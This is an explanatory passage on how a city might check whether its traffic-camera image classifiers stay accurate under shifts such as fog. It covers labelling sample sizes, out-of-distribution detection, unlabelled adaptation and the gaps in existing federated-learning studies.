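These numbers apply only if the city knows the 90% figure precisely. If it estimates that figure from a sample too, it needs about 540 labels before the shift and 540 after. The images must also be a random sample spread over time.

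Checking each of the 300 cameras with 250 labels takes 75,000 labels in total. A single sample of 250 images from the whole city is far less work to label, but it averages less than one image per camera. If the harbour camera fell from 90% to 40%, the citywide average would drop by only 0.17 percentage points.

The lowest measured accuracy, by contrast, can make a camera look worse than it is. If all 300 cameras were truly 90% accurate and the city labelled 200 images from each, the lowest result would probably be around 83% by chance. The city should therefore label a fresh sample from the worst few cameras before concluding that adaptation has failed there. It could use the unlabelled signals, such as AETTA's estimate or a rise in $C$, to choose which other cameras to check first.

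### Evidence from real data

Researchers have tested several federated methods on medical images, but the clients in these tests don't always represent separate hospitals. Fenoglio and colleagues tested FLUX on chest X-rays, and Li and colleagues tested FEROMA on the CheXpert collection. All of CheXpert's X-rays come from Stanford Hospital, so dividing them among clients doesn't reproduce the differences in scanners and patients between hospitals.

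DIsoN only detects unusual scans and leaves the diagnostic model unchanged. CITADEL's results for industrial sensing in factory networks are encouraging, but they also measure only detection. The ShiftEx tests used real satellite photographs, but the clients were simulated and had labels. Forsman and Jakobson used physical devices but gave them artificial data and correct labels.

None of these studies tests OOD detection and unlabelled adaptation together on real clients. Their results can't simply be combined, because adaptation changes the scores the detector uses, and the detector selects the images the model adapts to.

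The city could run such a test without putting traffic decisions at risk. Each camera would keep acting on its saved model while an adapted copy classified the same images in the background. Ten cameras, with 250 labels each in clear weather and another 250 in fog, would require 5,000 labels, or about seven hours of work at five seconds per label. Scooters may be rare in a random sample, so the city would also have to seek out images of them and report those results separately.
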